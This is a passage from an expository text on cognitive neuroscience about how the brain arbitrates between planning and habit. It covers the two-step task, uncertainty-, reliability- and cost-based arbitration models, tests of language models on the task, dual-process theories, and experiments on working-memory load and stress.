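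People may develop the same shortcuts. Mental load normally reduces the signs of planning in this task, but the anterior cingulate study cites evidence that this effect disappears after extensive training. The choices still look planned, though the process behind them may have become automatic. If so, a high w in an experienced person could partly measure a habit that produces the same choices as planning.

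Small changes in the task's design can also make its results harder to interpret. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, showed that purely model-free simulated choosers can produce the interaction between reward and transition under certain conditions. Many laboratories adapt the task, so a pattern that indicates planning in one version may not indicate it in another. The safest course is to simulate both model-free and planning choosers in the exact version that people will play.

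Feher da Silva and Hare then raised the opposite problem in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020). A person who plans with a mistaken world model can look partly model-free. For example, someone might pick A, land on blue, win, and conclude that A now usually leads to blue. Given that belief, picking A again is a sensible plan, but the standard analysis would count it as model-free. The students in the previous section who kept pressing a key for coins posed the same difficulty.

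Feher da Silva and Hare wrote fuller instructions, built around a story that explained the rare transitions. People's choices then looked mostly model-based. They concluded that much of the apparent mixture of model-based and model-free choice in earlier studies came from people misunderstanding the task.

In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action* (2022), Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues had people learn a variant of the task from experience, without explaining its structure. At first people's choices looked model-free, and only a minority later began to plan. Planning increased sharply after the experimenters explained the structure.

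The two results are compatible, since good instructions lead people to plan and most people don't learn to plan without instructions. The second result also counters the strongest version of the criticism, that the model-free pattern appears only because people are trying to plan but misunderstand the task. People with almost no world model still respond to reward, and simple model-free learning is a natural explanation. But the 17 people in the original study had heard an outline of the task's structure and still had to learn part of it. Their median weight of 0.39 is therefore not a fixed human trait, and probably reflects how well they understood the task as well as how their brains settle conflicts between planning and habit.

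Some researchers doubt that cached values are needed to explain people's choices in the task. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers whether people choose whole sequences of actions as single units, which could produce a similar pattern of choices. *Active inference and the two-step task* offers another explanation, a chooser that uses the known transitions and seeks information as well as reward. It might pick a symbol partly to find out whether that symbol has started to yield rewards. Its only habit is a tendency to repeat its first-stage choice.

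Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, added reaction times to this model and fitted it to data from 23 people who had heard one of the fuller stories. They estimated that it beat the usual mixture of planning and model-free learning for about nine in ten participants. They note that in an earlier comparison without reaction times, this kind of model won on two of four datasets and roughly tied on the others. The new version predicted how long people took over their second choice but not their first, which planning is supposed to govern. The model is therefore a serious rival to the mixture but can't yet replace it. It shows that a planner with some curiosity and a tendency to repeat itself can account for many choices that the formula would divide between two controllers.

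### Language models on the task

Since the task needs only choices, researchers have also given it to language models. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 of them with a story about space travel. On each of 20 days, the model chose a spaceship, arrived at one of two planets and chose an alien to trade with, who gave it either treasure or junk. The prompt listed the results of earlier trips. The score for planning was the size of the interaction between reward and transition.

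The proprietary models that could do the task scored at least as high as people, and GPT-4 scored well above people. Larger models generally looked more like planners. Telling five of the models to identify the general principles before answering more than doubled their average score, while asking them to reason step by step raised it by about 65 per cent. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

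The design has a problem that would remain with newer models. The prompt offered "the spaceship to planet X or planet Y", so each first choice named its usual destination, which human players in the original study had to learn. A language model could produce the full pattern of a planner by choosing the name of the planet it had just visited if it found treasure there, and the other name if it found junk. For example, after boarding the ship to Y, landing on X by accident and finding treasure, it would choose X. Akam and colleagues warned about this kind of shortcut, and the wording of the prompt provides most of what a model needs to use it.

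More recent work has tested how well language models predict people's choices. The best-known example is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) compares Centaur's published results on the two-step task with those of other systems. When the scores are converted into probabilities, Centaur gave the choice a person made on a typical trial a probability of about 60 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the mixture of planning and model-free learning and 50 per cent for guessing. The task was presented to Centaur with a cover story that was not in its training data.

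Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of human thought. Da Pelo and colleagues object that a system trained to predict human choices will predict them by whatever means work. To support this, they let five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, look up data about the task's rewards without training them on human choices. These models reached between 56 and 58 per cent. When they removed the reward information for the current trial, the two models they retested did little better than guessing.

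This is a rough comparison. Da Pelo and colleagues estimated the probabilities by asking for each of 300 choices 150 times, while Centaur's came directly from the model. Since the fit collapsed without the reward data, their systems may also have had help that Centaur did not. But that possibility supports their argument, because a system can match people's choices by consulting useful records, and we can't tell from the match alone whether it did.

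They also argue that Centaur's mechanism can't be the human one, because its weights stay fixed during the task. It therefore can't adjust a stored value after each reward, as model-free learning requires, and has to work from the written history in its prompt. This seems right. They also claim that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for combining transition probabilities with the values of the planets. This claim is weaker, because they infer it from the network's architecture. A single pass through a large network could contain such a calculation, and researchers would have to examine the network's internals to find out.

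Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, did look inside language models, though for a different purpose. They grouped the models' internal features by function and examined which groups were active when a language model predicted a person's choices better than the usual two-controller model did. They used the results to revise the two-controller model, for instance by letting the balance between planning and model-free control change with uncertainty, and by allowing sudden switches of strategy. The revised version fitted new data from 206 people and from another 100 better than the original did, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also did better than a revision based on behaviour alone.

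That result means a constant w is probably too simple to describe people. It doesn't show that a language model contains two controllers and weighs them, and Sun and colleagues say they assume no such equivalence with the brain. Fitting the formula to a language model's choices gives a value of w, but fitting it to the chooser with two stored rules would give a high w even though that chooser has no planner.

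A harder version of the spaceship task would help rule out the simplest shortcuts. The experimenter could give the ships neutral names and, partway through, reverse where they usually land without saying so. A model that kept choosing by the old associations would start to lose treasure, while one that used its record of where each ship had landed could recover. Recovery would show only that the model's choices depended on what the ships led to. It would not show whether a separate planner produced those choices, or whether such a planner would prevail against a strong learned response.

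## How control is thought to pass between the two

A planning weight describes how much planning contributes to someone's choices, but doesn't explain why it is high or low, or when it should change. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed an explanation in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioural control*, and many later theories build on or depart from it. They suggested that each controller tracks the uncertainty of its own estimates, and that the brain acts on the less uncertain estimate.

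### The less uncertain estimate

In this model, an action's value is the probability that it will eventually bring a reward, so it lies between 0 and 1. Daw, Niv and Dayan gave each controller a probability distribution over the values the action might have, instead of a single stored number. The mean is the controller's best estimate, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) measures the controller's uncertainty.

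This kind of uncertainty differs from risk, which remains even when the odds are known. A rat may know that a lever delivers a reward exactly half the time and still be unable to predict whether the next press will be rewarded. Suppose instead that a rat doesn't know the odds and starts by treating every reward probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 5 rewards in 10 presses, its estimate is 0.5 with a variance of about 0.019. After 50 rewards in 100 presses, the estimate is still 0.5, but the variance is about 0.002. The rat now knows the odds much more precisely, though the next outcome is as hard to predict as before.

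When the rat has to choose, the model compares the planner's variance for each action with that of the model-free controller, or *cache* for short. It adopts the mean of whichever distribution has the smaller variance, even if the other mean is higher. The planner might therefore supply the value of pressing a lever while the cache supplies the value of pulling a chain. A common formula called *softmax* then turns the values into choice probabilities. The probability of choosing an action with value Q is proportional to e^(βQ), where the slope β sets how strongly the choice favours the higher-valued action.

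Planning has the advantage early in training because it makes fuller use of each experience. Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet. When the rat finds its first pellets, the planner can immediately calculate that pressing is worthwhile, because its model already links pressing to a full tray. The cache learns one step at a time, as in the closed-bridge example, so its value for pressing rises only on later trials. Daw, Niv and Dayan gave both controllers the same uncertainty at the start of their simulations, and the planner was always more certain early in training.

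More training narrows the gap but doesn't make either controller completely certain. The model assumes that the world can change, so old observations gradually lose relevance and each controller in effect relies on a limited stretch of recent experience. This limit is a bigger problem for the cache, which needs more data.

On these assumptions alone, the planner's estimates would always remain more reliable than the cache's. The cache can become more reliable only because search introduces errors. A brain has to approximate when it searches, and the model represents the resulting errors as *computational noise*, which adds to the planner's variance at every step. Looking up a cached value adds hardly any noise.

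The effects of practice, distance and complexity all follow from this. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, so the planner has to search one step further to estimate its value. Early in training, the planner's estimate is still more certain than the cache's, and devaluing the food reduces pressing. With practice, the variance of the cache's estimate falls below that of the planner's, which computational noise keeps from falling as far, and pressing becomes insensitive to devaluation. Entering the tray is only one step from the food, so the planner's estimate for it can remain more certain however long the training lasts. If the rat has two actions that earn two foods, its experience is spread over more situations and it has less recent evidence about each, so the planner's estimate stays more certain even for pressing.

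The model therefore reproduces the difference between Adams's overtrained rats and the rats that Colwill and Rescorla trained on two actions. The evidence on an action's distance from the reward is weaker. In the experiment they used, Daw, Niv and Dayan had to pool data from the intact rats with data from two groups with brain lesions to show clearly that tray entries stayed sensitive to devaluation, and they knew of few other reports on overtrained tray entries.

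The overtraining result also depends on the noise term, whose size Daw, Niv and Dayan assumed rather than measured in rats. Without noise, the planner would remain more certain than the habit system about everything, and the model would predict that no rat forms a habit. They were trying to explain a pattern across experiments, not match exact rates of pressing. That pattern has since proved hard to find in people, so there is little human evidence for this explanation of overtraining.

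The proposal makes predictions beyond the results it was built on. Unexpected changes in a task should favour planning, because they leave fewer relevant observations, and mentally demanding tasks should discourage it. Caching should do relatively well where one situation can lead at random to many others, since a search would have to follow every branch, and search should do relatively well where several situations lead to the same one.

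Daw, Niv and Dayan also disagreed with the common view in economics that impulses and emotions interfere with a rational planner. In their model, both controllers pursue the same reward, and relying on the cache is sensible whenever its estimates are better than the planner's. So the whole system may still be choosing well when habit overrides the planner.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. An overtrained rat has eaten pellets that made it ill and is now back at the lever. The planner uses its knowledge that the pellets are now unpleasant and values pressing at 0, with a variance of 0.02. The cache still values pressing at 0.9, with a variance of 0.01. The rat could do something else instead, such as explore the cage, which both controllers value at 0.3. With a softmax slope of 5, the probability that the rat presses is

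P(press) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × (Q − 0.3)))

where Q is the value of pressing that the brain ends up using.

| How the brain settles on a value | Value of pressing | Probability of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the estimate with the smaller variance | 0.9 | 95% |
| It averages the estimates, weighting each by its certainty | 0.6 | 82% |
| It uses only the planner's estimate | 0 | 18% |

The middle row uses a softer rule that Daw, Niv and Dayan mention as an alternative. It weights each estimate by one divided by its variance, giving weights of 50 for the planner and 100 for the cache. The weighted average is therefore (50 × 0 + 100 × 0.9) / 150 = 0.6. In the two-step task's terms, the planning weight is one third.

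Before the illness, both controllers would have assigned pressing a value of 0.9, and the rat would have pressed 95 per cent of the time under any of these rules. Under the hard rule in the first row, devaluation does not change that rate. Under the averaging rule, the rate falls by only 13 percentage points, so in a small experiment the rat could easily appear purely habitual even though planning supplies a third of the weight.

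The two rules also differ in how control passes. Suppose the planner slowly becomes more certain while everything else stays the same. Under the hard rule, the probability of pressing stays at 95 per cent until the planner's variance falls to 0.01, then drops to 18 per cent. Under the averaging rule, the probability is 68 per cent at that point and drops below 50 per cent only when the planner's variance is under 0.005, which makes the planner twice as certain as the cache. Averaging over many rats could hide this difference, because abrupt switches at different times look gradual across the group.

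In this example, the more certain controller is wrong. The cache's low variance reflects the rat's long experience of pressing for good pellets, and the rat has not pressed for them since they made it ill. The planner has the relevant information, but the rule compares only the variances, not what produced them. Arbitration by certainty can therefore favour the wrong controller just after an important change, even if it works well on average.

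### The search for an arbitrator

Keeping a full probability distribution for every action would take a lot of computation. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, instead proposed a rule based on each controller's *reliability*, meaning how well it has been predicting. The model-free controller is reliable if its recent reward prediction errors have been small, and the planner is reliable if the same is true of its *state prediction errors*, the gaps between the situations it expected and those that occurred. If the world model gives a situation a probability of 0.9 and that situation occurs, the state prediction error is 0.1.

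A brain could track reliability with little more than a running average:

new average = old average + η × (size of the latest error − old average)

Here η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old errors lose their influence. According to Kool and colleagues, the full model uses roughly this rule for the model-free controller and a more elaborate, Bayesian estimate for the planner. It also includes a bias toward model-free control, because planning takes effort. The model produces a single planning weight for all available actions, whereas Daw, Niv and Dayan compared the controllers separately for each action.

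Lee and colleagues scanned people's brains for activity that rose and fell with these quantities. They found signals of reliability, and of the comparison between the two reliabilities, in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe. The connection between this region and areas that track model-free values also changed with the amount of planning. They therefore suggested that the arbitrator acts on the model-free system when planning should take over. That would be roughly the reverse of the overtrained rats, in which activity in the infralimbic cortex seemed to keep knowledge of the outcome from controlling lever pressing.

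These results show that activity in the region correlates with a quantity in a model of people's choices, but not that the activity sets the balance between planning and habit. A region that responded to surprise or difficulty could produce a similar signal, because both tend to change when predictions fail.

*Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when planning becomes harder. Twenty-four adults, 22 of them in a scanner, made two choices in a row to collect silver, red or blue tokens. Each trial began by showing what each colour was worth, for instance 6 cents for silver, 1 for red and 9 for blue. Because these values kept changing, a cached value was often out of date, while a planner could aim for whichever token was currently worth most. Choices led to their usual next screen 90 per cent of the time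 in some blocks of trials and 50 per cent in others. The second screen offered either two options or four.

Once someone has learned the 90 per cent transitions, the state prediction error is 0.1 on nine trials in ten and 0.9 on the other, for an average of 0.18. With even odds, the error is always 0.5, however well the person knows the odds. Unlike the variance rule, a rule based on prediction errors therefore makes the planner look unreliable when the world is random as well as when the planner hasn't learned the odds. The two rules may still lead to similar behaviour in this task, since even a perfect plan can't reach the intended screen more than half the time when the odds are even.

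Kim and colleagues found that people tended to plan more when they had more options, and fell back on model-free control only when the transitions were also unpredictable. They had expected four options to make planning too difficult and increase reliance on model-free control. The increase in planning fits Daw, Niv and Dayan's explanation of complexity, in which having more options leaves people with less experience of each, putting the cache at a disadvantage. The return to model-free control when both difficulties were present suggests that planning has a limit that reliability alone doesn't capture.

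To learn how task complexity affects arbitration, Kim and colleagues compared 117 combinations of assumptions about learning, exploration and switching between the controllers. They also measured how often people's choices matched those of an ideal planner that knew the whole task. Simulated planners matched the ideal more often than simulated model-free choosers in all four conditions, so the match rate is a reasonable proxy for planning. But people can also fall short of the ideal because they are tired or distracted. In the brain scans, the way the inferior prefrontal cortex represented the reliability of the two systems changed with complexity, though this evidence is also correlational.

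Other scans support parts of this account. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* reports scans of 28 people. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and insula tracked state prediction errors, and activity in the ventral striatum tracked reward prediction errors. Ding's thesis at the California Institute of Technology extends the reliability account to three types of prediction error.

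However, the arbitration signal may not be specific to planning and habit. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* examined how people weigh advice from others against their own experience, and found a signal in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex that overlapped with the one Lee and colleagues had reported. Perhaps the region compares sources of information in general. A review by Doll, Simon and Daw also notes that signs of planning keep appearing in regions that researchers had assigned to model-free learning, such as the ventral striatum in the two-step task.

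Finding out what a region contributes requires changing its activity. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) had 25 adults perform 201 trials of the two-step task on each of three days. Before each session, the researchers applied magnetic pulses that dampen activity in the cortex for at least 20 minutes. They targeted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the matching area on the left, and, for comparison, the top of the head. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex lies higher up than the region Lee and colleagues studied.

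People planned less after stimulation of the right side than after stimulation of the top of the head (p = 0.01), while their model-free control did not change clearly (p = 0.20). Stimulating the left side had no overall effect, although people with a larger working memory relied more on planning afterwards than people with a smaller one. The direct comparison of the left and right sides was not significant (p = 0.13), so the evidence that the right side matters more is weak.

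This experiment is causal and indicates that planning depends on the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but it doesn't show that the region arbitrates. Smittenaar and colleagues suggest that the pulses damaged the planner's predictions, making them less certain and so reducing their influence. In that case, the arbitrator was working normally and responding to a worse planner. But the same choices would result if people planned less well and the balance between the controllers stayed the same.

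Research on monkeys is similarly ambiguous. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* concerns a different conflict, between learning which picture is rewarded and learning which side of the screen is. Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum relied more on the side and responded faster. The researchers argue that the damage may have made the monkeys less willing to make an effort, without harming arbitration itself. To identify an arbitrator, an experiment would have to change the balance between two controllers without impairing either.

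### Whether planning is worth the time

Rules based on certainty or reliability choose the controller whose predictions seem better, but they give little weight to the time and effort planning takes. In a different approach, the brain plans only when the expected gain outweighs that time and effort. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) modeled this trade-off for time in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. In their model, planning gives accurate values but is slow, whereas in the model of Daw, Niv and Dayan, planning is prone to error.

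The benefit of planning depends on whether it would change the choice. Suppose the cached values favour action A over action B. Finding out A's true value is useful only if it turns out to be lower than B's estimated value, so that the animal should switch to B. The gain is then the difference between the two. Finding out B's true value is useful only if it turns out to be higher than A's estimated value. Keramati and colleagues average the possible gains over the cache's own probability distribution for the action, and call the result the *value of perfect information*. The animal plans if

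value of perfect information > average reward per second × seconds needed to plan

The right-hand side is the reward the animal could expect to collect if it acted quickly and didn't stop to think.

An example, again with illustrative numbers, shows how practice affects whether planning is worthwhile. The cached value of B is 0.5. The cached value of A is 0.6, but its true value is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. If it is 0.9, planning changes nothing. If it is 0.3, planning leads the animal to switch to B and gain 0.2. The expected gain is therefore 0.1. If planning takes 2 seconds and the animal usually earns 0.03 per second, it gives up 0.06 by planning, so planning is worthwhile. In richer surroundings that yield 0.08 per second, it would give up 0.16, so it is better to act at once. Now suppose practice has narrowed A's possible values to 0.65 and 0.55. Both are above 0.5, so planning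 could not change the choice, and the animal should stop planning even if planning would lose it almost no reward.

In simulations with 3,000 runs, Keramati and colleagues devalued the food after either 40 or 240 training trials. The simulated animals immediately stopped favouring the lever if the food was devalued after 40 trials, but kept pressing it if that happened after 240. Planning had stopped after roughly 100 trials because the values of the available actions had become clearly different. ModelDB's *Speed/accuracy trade-off between the habitual and the goal-directed processes*, a later implementation of the model, reproduced the devaluation result.

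The model also predicts what happens later in the test. As the animal keeps pressing without reward, its average reward falls, so it gives up less by taking time to plan. The cached values also become less clearly different. Eventually the model starts planning again and pressing drops. An experimenter who measured only the first few minutes would therefore see a habit and miss the later return to deliberation.

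Rats show outward signs of such a change with practice. At a fork in a maze, a rat that is still learning often pauses and looks back and forth between the paths, and it does this less after long training. In an experiment where people had to discover the correct response, they also took longer to start responding while they were still working out the rule. Once they had started, their movements took the same time as before, which suggests a change in deciding rather than general hesitancy. However, the model predicts that choice time grows in proportion to the number of options, while in people it grows with the logarithm of that number.

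The two theories make different predictions about animals that have two levers. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory, planning stays in control because having two actions gives the animal less experience with each. In Keramati and colleagues' theory, planning stays in control because the two foods are about equally good, so the choice between them stays close. If one food were much better, their model predicts that long training would turn the choice into a habit despite the two levers. Training rats with equal and unequal foods and then devaluing one food could therefore help decide between the theories.

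Planning can be partial. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual goal-directed spectrum* describes a three-step task in which people under time pressure planned fewer steps ahead and used cached values in place of planning the remaining steps.

### Raising the stakes

Time is only one possible drawback of planning. People often avoid mental effort when they are free to choose between tasks, and will accept more of it for money. Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen built on such findings in 2013 with a theory called the *expected value of control*. As Kool and colleagues describe it, the brain takes the reward it expects from an action, subtracts the cost of the mental control it needs for that action, and picks the action with the highest result. The theory covers concentration and self-control in general, with planning as one case.

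Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) tested this idea in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* by changing how much was at stake. They could not rely on the original two-step task alone, because planning hardly increases earnings in it. In an earlier experiment with 197 people, those who planned more in that task did not clearly earn more (the correlation between planning and earnings was 0.10). In a new version of the task with 184 people, the correlation was 0.55.

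The new version has two starting screens, each with its own pair of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other always flies to a second planet. Suppose a person starts on the first screen, flies to the red planet and finds a large reward. If the next trial starts on the second screen, a planner will pick the ship that goes to the red planet. A model-free chooser has learned only about the ship it took, so the reward doesn't help it on the second screen.

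Each trial in the stakes experiment began with a cue showing whether the rewards would be normal or five times larger. Higher stakes led people to plan more in the new task but made no difference in the original one. People therefore seem to have increased planning only where it would earn them more.

Subtracting a penalty for effort from expected earnings produces this pattern. If planning earns 0.70 points per trial in the new task, habit earns 0.65, and the penalty for planning is 0.10, then planning is worth only 0.60 and habit is better. With five times the reward, planning is worth 3.50 − 0.10 = 3.40 and habit 3.25, so planning is better. If both controllers earn the same, as they roughly do in the original task, planning is still worse by the size of the penalty after rewards are multiplied by five.

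A rule based only on uncertainty can't explain why people planned more at high stakes. Multiplying every reward by five multiplies both variances by 25, so the smaller one stays smaller. Measures of reliability also stay the same, because a larger prize doesn't improve either controller's predictions. Keramati and colleagues could explain the increase by scaling up the benefit of planning on high-stakes trials. But their model assumes planning always gives accurate values, so it would then tend to predict an increase in the original task too.

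Kool and colleagues regard these experiments as the first evidence that the brain counts the effort of planning against it. The evidence is indirect, since nobody measured how heavily that effort counts. The two tasks also differ in more than how much planning increases reward. The new one has deterministic transitions and gives rewards on a scale, which makes it easier to follow, and people may need to understand a task well before they can respond to an incentive to plan. The brain could also weigh both uncertainty and effort, relying on the more reliable controller but planning more when a good decision is worth the effort. The retreat from planning in the hardest condition of Kim's experiment suggests that it does something like this.

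### The regress objection

Deciding before every choice whether planning is worthwhile is itself a calculation about consequences. If that calculation takes planning, the brain would first have to decide whether this extra planning was worthwhile, and so on without end. Even one extra layer could take as much effort as habit was supposed to save. Kool and colleagues raise this objection against models that calculate the value of information explicitly, including Keramati's.

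The regress stops if some level of the process takes so little computation that the brain can run it without first asking whether it is worthwhile. Keramati and colleagues had already designed their rule with this in mind. A direct formula gives the value of perfect information using only the distributions that the cache already holds, without any search through possible futures. The rule estimates the reward lost by taking time to plan from a running average of past rewards. It therefore does not require planning to decide whether to plan, though whether neurons could evaluate the formula easily is an open question. The reliability rule also needs little extra computation, since both controllers already need their prediction errors for learning.

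Kool and colleagues favour the view that arbitration is itself a habit. They propose that the brain stores a value for each controller. After using one, it compares the reward, minus a penalty for effort, with the stored value and adjusts that value slightly. It then favours the controller with the higher value, much as a rat learns to favour a lever. Some AI systems learn when to plan in a similar way. In the stakes experiment, people could have learned separate values for trials with and without a high-stakes cue. In that case, the effect of the stakes should grow with experience. If people in an unfamiliar task planned more on the first high-stakes trial, they would have to rely on something they had learned elsewhere or on a rough calculation.

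These answers meet the objection, but they give up some of the flexibility that makes planning useful. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can fail when only the planner receives new information, for example through spoken instructions. The closed bridge is one such case. After years of easy trips, the driver's cached values clearly favour the bridge, with little uncertainty, so the calculated benefit of planning at the junction is close to zero, and the radio report does not change it. A stored value for each controller would do no better, because planning has never led to a better result at this junction. Unless the news triggers planning, the driver turns toward the bridge while knowing that it is closed.

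## When deliberation governs what people do

The driver who turns toward a bridge despite knowing it is closed has the right information but fails to use it. Psychologists who study reasoning developed their own theories about such failures, largely apart from the research on habit in rats. *Dual-process theories* hold that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic and the other slow and effortful, and that what they do depends on which one supplies the answer.

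### Two designs for fast and slow thinking

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people think of ten cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Daniel Kahneman made puzzles like this famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He calls the fast process System 1 and the slow one System 2. System 1 constantly proposes answers, and System 2 accepts most of them without much checking. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich call this design *default-interventionist*, meaning that people act on the fast answer unless deliberation intervenes. On this view, the driver turns toward the bridge because nothing at the junction prompted deliberation.

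Steven Sloman proposed a different design in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning* (1996). Both processes work on a problem at the same time, and they compete if they disagree. His main evidence was that people can feel drawn to an answer they know is wrong. Two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you measure them, and ten cents still sounds like the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem after you do the algebra. On this view, the driver's knowledge of the closure was active at the junction but lost the competition with habit.

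The designs suggest different remedies. A driver who never started deliberating needs a reminder, but a reminder may not be enough if deliberation started and lost to habit.

Each design also has a problem. If slow thinking always runs alongside fast thinking, it is hard to see what effort the fast process saves. If slow thinking runs only when needed, some process has to detect the need, but detecting a mistake seems to require the deliberation that hasn't started yet. The previous section described the same regress in theories of arbitration.

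Bence Bago and Wim De Neys looked at this more closely in *The Smart System 1* (2019) by having people answer the bat-and-ball problem twice, first in a hurry while holding a pattern in memory, and then with time to think. Many of those who ended with the right answer had already given it the first time, so deliberation had not corrected them. De Neys suggests that the fast process can produce more than one answer, and that people start to deliberate when these answers are about equally strong. That would stop the regress, since detecting that the answers are close in strength takes no reasoning. It would also mean that nothing prompts someone to deliberate when they have a single strong habit and no competing impulse.

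### Do the features belong together?

Dolan and Dayan call the many versions of the distinction between reflective and reflexive choice "only partly compatible", so fast and slow thinking may not correspond exactly to model-free and model-based control. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* is less careful, and equates fast thinking with model-free control and slow thinking with model-based control.

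Fast and slow thinking don't correspond exactly to habit and planning. In the bat-and-ball problem, the fast answer of ten cents is not a cached value, because nobody learned to give it from past rewards. The slow answer of five cents comes from algebra, which isn't model-based control either because it doesn't predict the consequences of any action. Fast thinking also includes recognizing an angry face and finishing a familiar phrase. A rat that stops pressing a lever for food that made it ill passes the standard test of goal-directed action, though few psychologists would say it had deliberated.

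David Melnikoff and John Bargh attacked the division of mental processes into two types in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). Dual-process theories commonly describe a process by whether it is intentional, conscious, controllable and efficient, where efficient means that it needs little attention. These four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations, but if there are only two types of process, only two combinations should occur. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown this, and that mixed cases are easy to find. A practised typist intends to write a sentence but pays no attention to the individual keys. Someone who sees the word "red" printed in green can't help reading it, yet is aware of reading it.

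Gordon Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Valerie Thompson replied in the same year that they had never claimed the features always go together. The version Evans and Stanovich defend defines a slow process as one that needs working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. A fast process runs without working memory once something triggers it. Speed and awareness often accompany this difference but don't define it.

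I find no need to choose a winner here, but the reply does have a price.

Narrowing the distinction to a claim about working memory saves it, but we can then no longer tell from the speed of a response which process produced it. The narrower claim is easier to test, because if deliberation needs working memory, filling up working memory should stop it.

### Giving people a second task

In *The Curse of Planning* (2013), Otto, Gershman and colleagues had people do the two-step task, with a second task competing for their attention on some trials. Those trials began with two numbers, one larger in value and the other printed larger. People had to remember both until the end of the trial, when they had to say which side had held the larger value or the larger print. Kool and colleagues describe people as relying heavily on model-free control on these trials and showing almost no planning. The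 same people planned on trials without the numbers, so the balance between planning and model-free control can shift from one choice to the next.

Differences between people support the same conclusion. Kool and colleagues report that people who do badly on tests of resisting a misleading response plan less in the two-step task, and that children show almost no planning in it.

Practice can make planning less vulnerable to a second task. *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015) used the same pair of tasks over three days. One group of 22 people did both tasks every day. On the first day, the number task lowered their planning weight by 0.12 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). Another 23 people practised only the two-step task for two days and added the number task on the third. It did not detectably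 lower their planning weight. They remembered the numbers about as well as the first group had on its first day (83 per cent correct against 82), so they had not protected their planning by neglecting the number task.

Remembering numbers still made even the practised group learn more slowly from recent rewards and choose more erratically, but the balance between planning and model-free control did not change.

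This is evidence against equating planning with slow, effortful thought. Economides and colleagues suggest that the brain may come to do the calculation more efficiently or in different areas, or that supporting tasks such as recognizing the symbols may take less effort. They also suggest that people may plan at the end of a trial and store the result for the next one, much as in Dyna. The sceptical explanation from the section on the two-step task applies here too, since practised people may have learned a shortcut that only looks like planning.

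A full working memory also does not put just any automatic process in control. *The neurocognitive role of working memory load* (2023) studied Pavlovian bias, the tendency to approach signals of reward and hold back from signals of punishment, even when the opposite response would work better. A memory task slowed people's learning and made their choices more random, but did not strengthen the bias. Someone who saw only that the choices got worse could have wrongly concluded that instinct had taken over.

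Brain damage can weaken deliberate control more permanently. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, who had trouble finding their way to new destinations. When they failed, they often ended up somewhere familiar.

### Stress

Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf reported in 2009 that stress makes people act from habit. Their volunteers held a hand in ice water while an unfriendly experimenter watched and filmed them. The volunteers then learned which symbols on a screen were likely to bring a sip of chocolate milk or orange juice, and ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Afterwards, unstressed people chose the symbol for the drink that matched what they had eaten less often, while stressed people kept choosing it. The effect was large, accounting for about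 20 per cent of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. A year later, Schwabe and Wolf found a similar effect when the stress came after the learning.

Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, repeated both experiments with larger groups, analysing data from 80 people in one and 95 in the other. They registered their plans beforehand and got the original materials from Schwabe. The ice water raised blood pressure and the stress hormone cortisol, as intended, but stressed and unstressed people behaved alike. A Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against the original effect in both experiments.

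The unstressed people did not show goal-directed control either. They chose the symbols for the devalued and the still-valued drink about equally often. Stress can't remove a sensitivity that was already absent, so these experiments could not really test the claim. The food is a likely reason. In the first experiment, a large meal cut people's hunger from 57 to 8 on a scale of 100, but afterwards they liked the two drinks about equally. In the second, they liked the devalued drink less but still rated it around 70 out of 100. People may have kept choosing it because they still wanted it, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue about other experiments with snacks.

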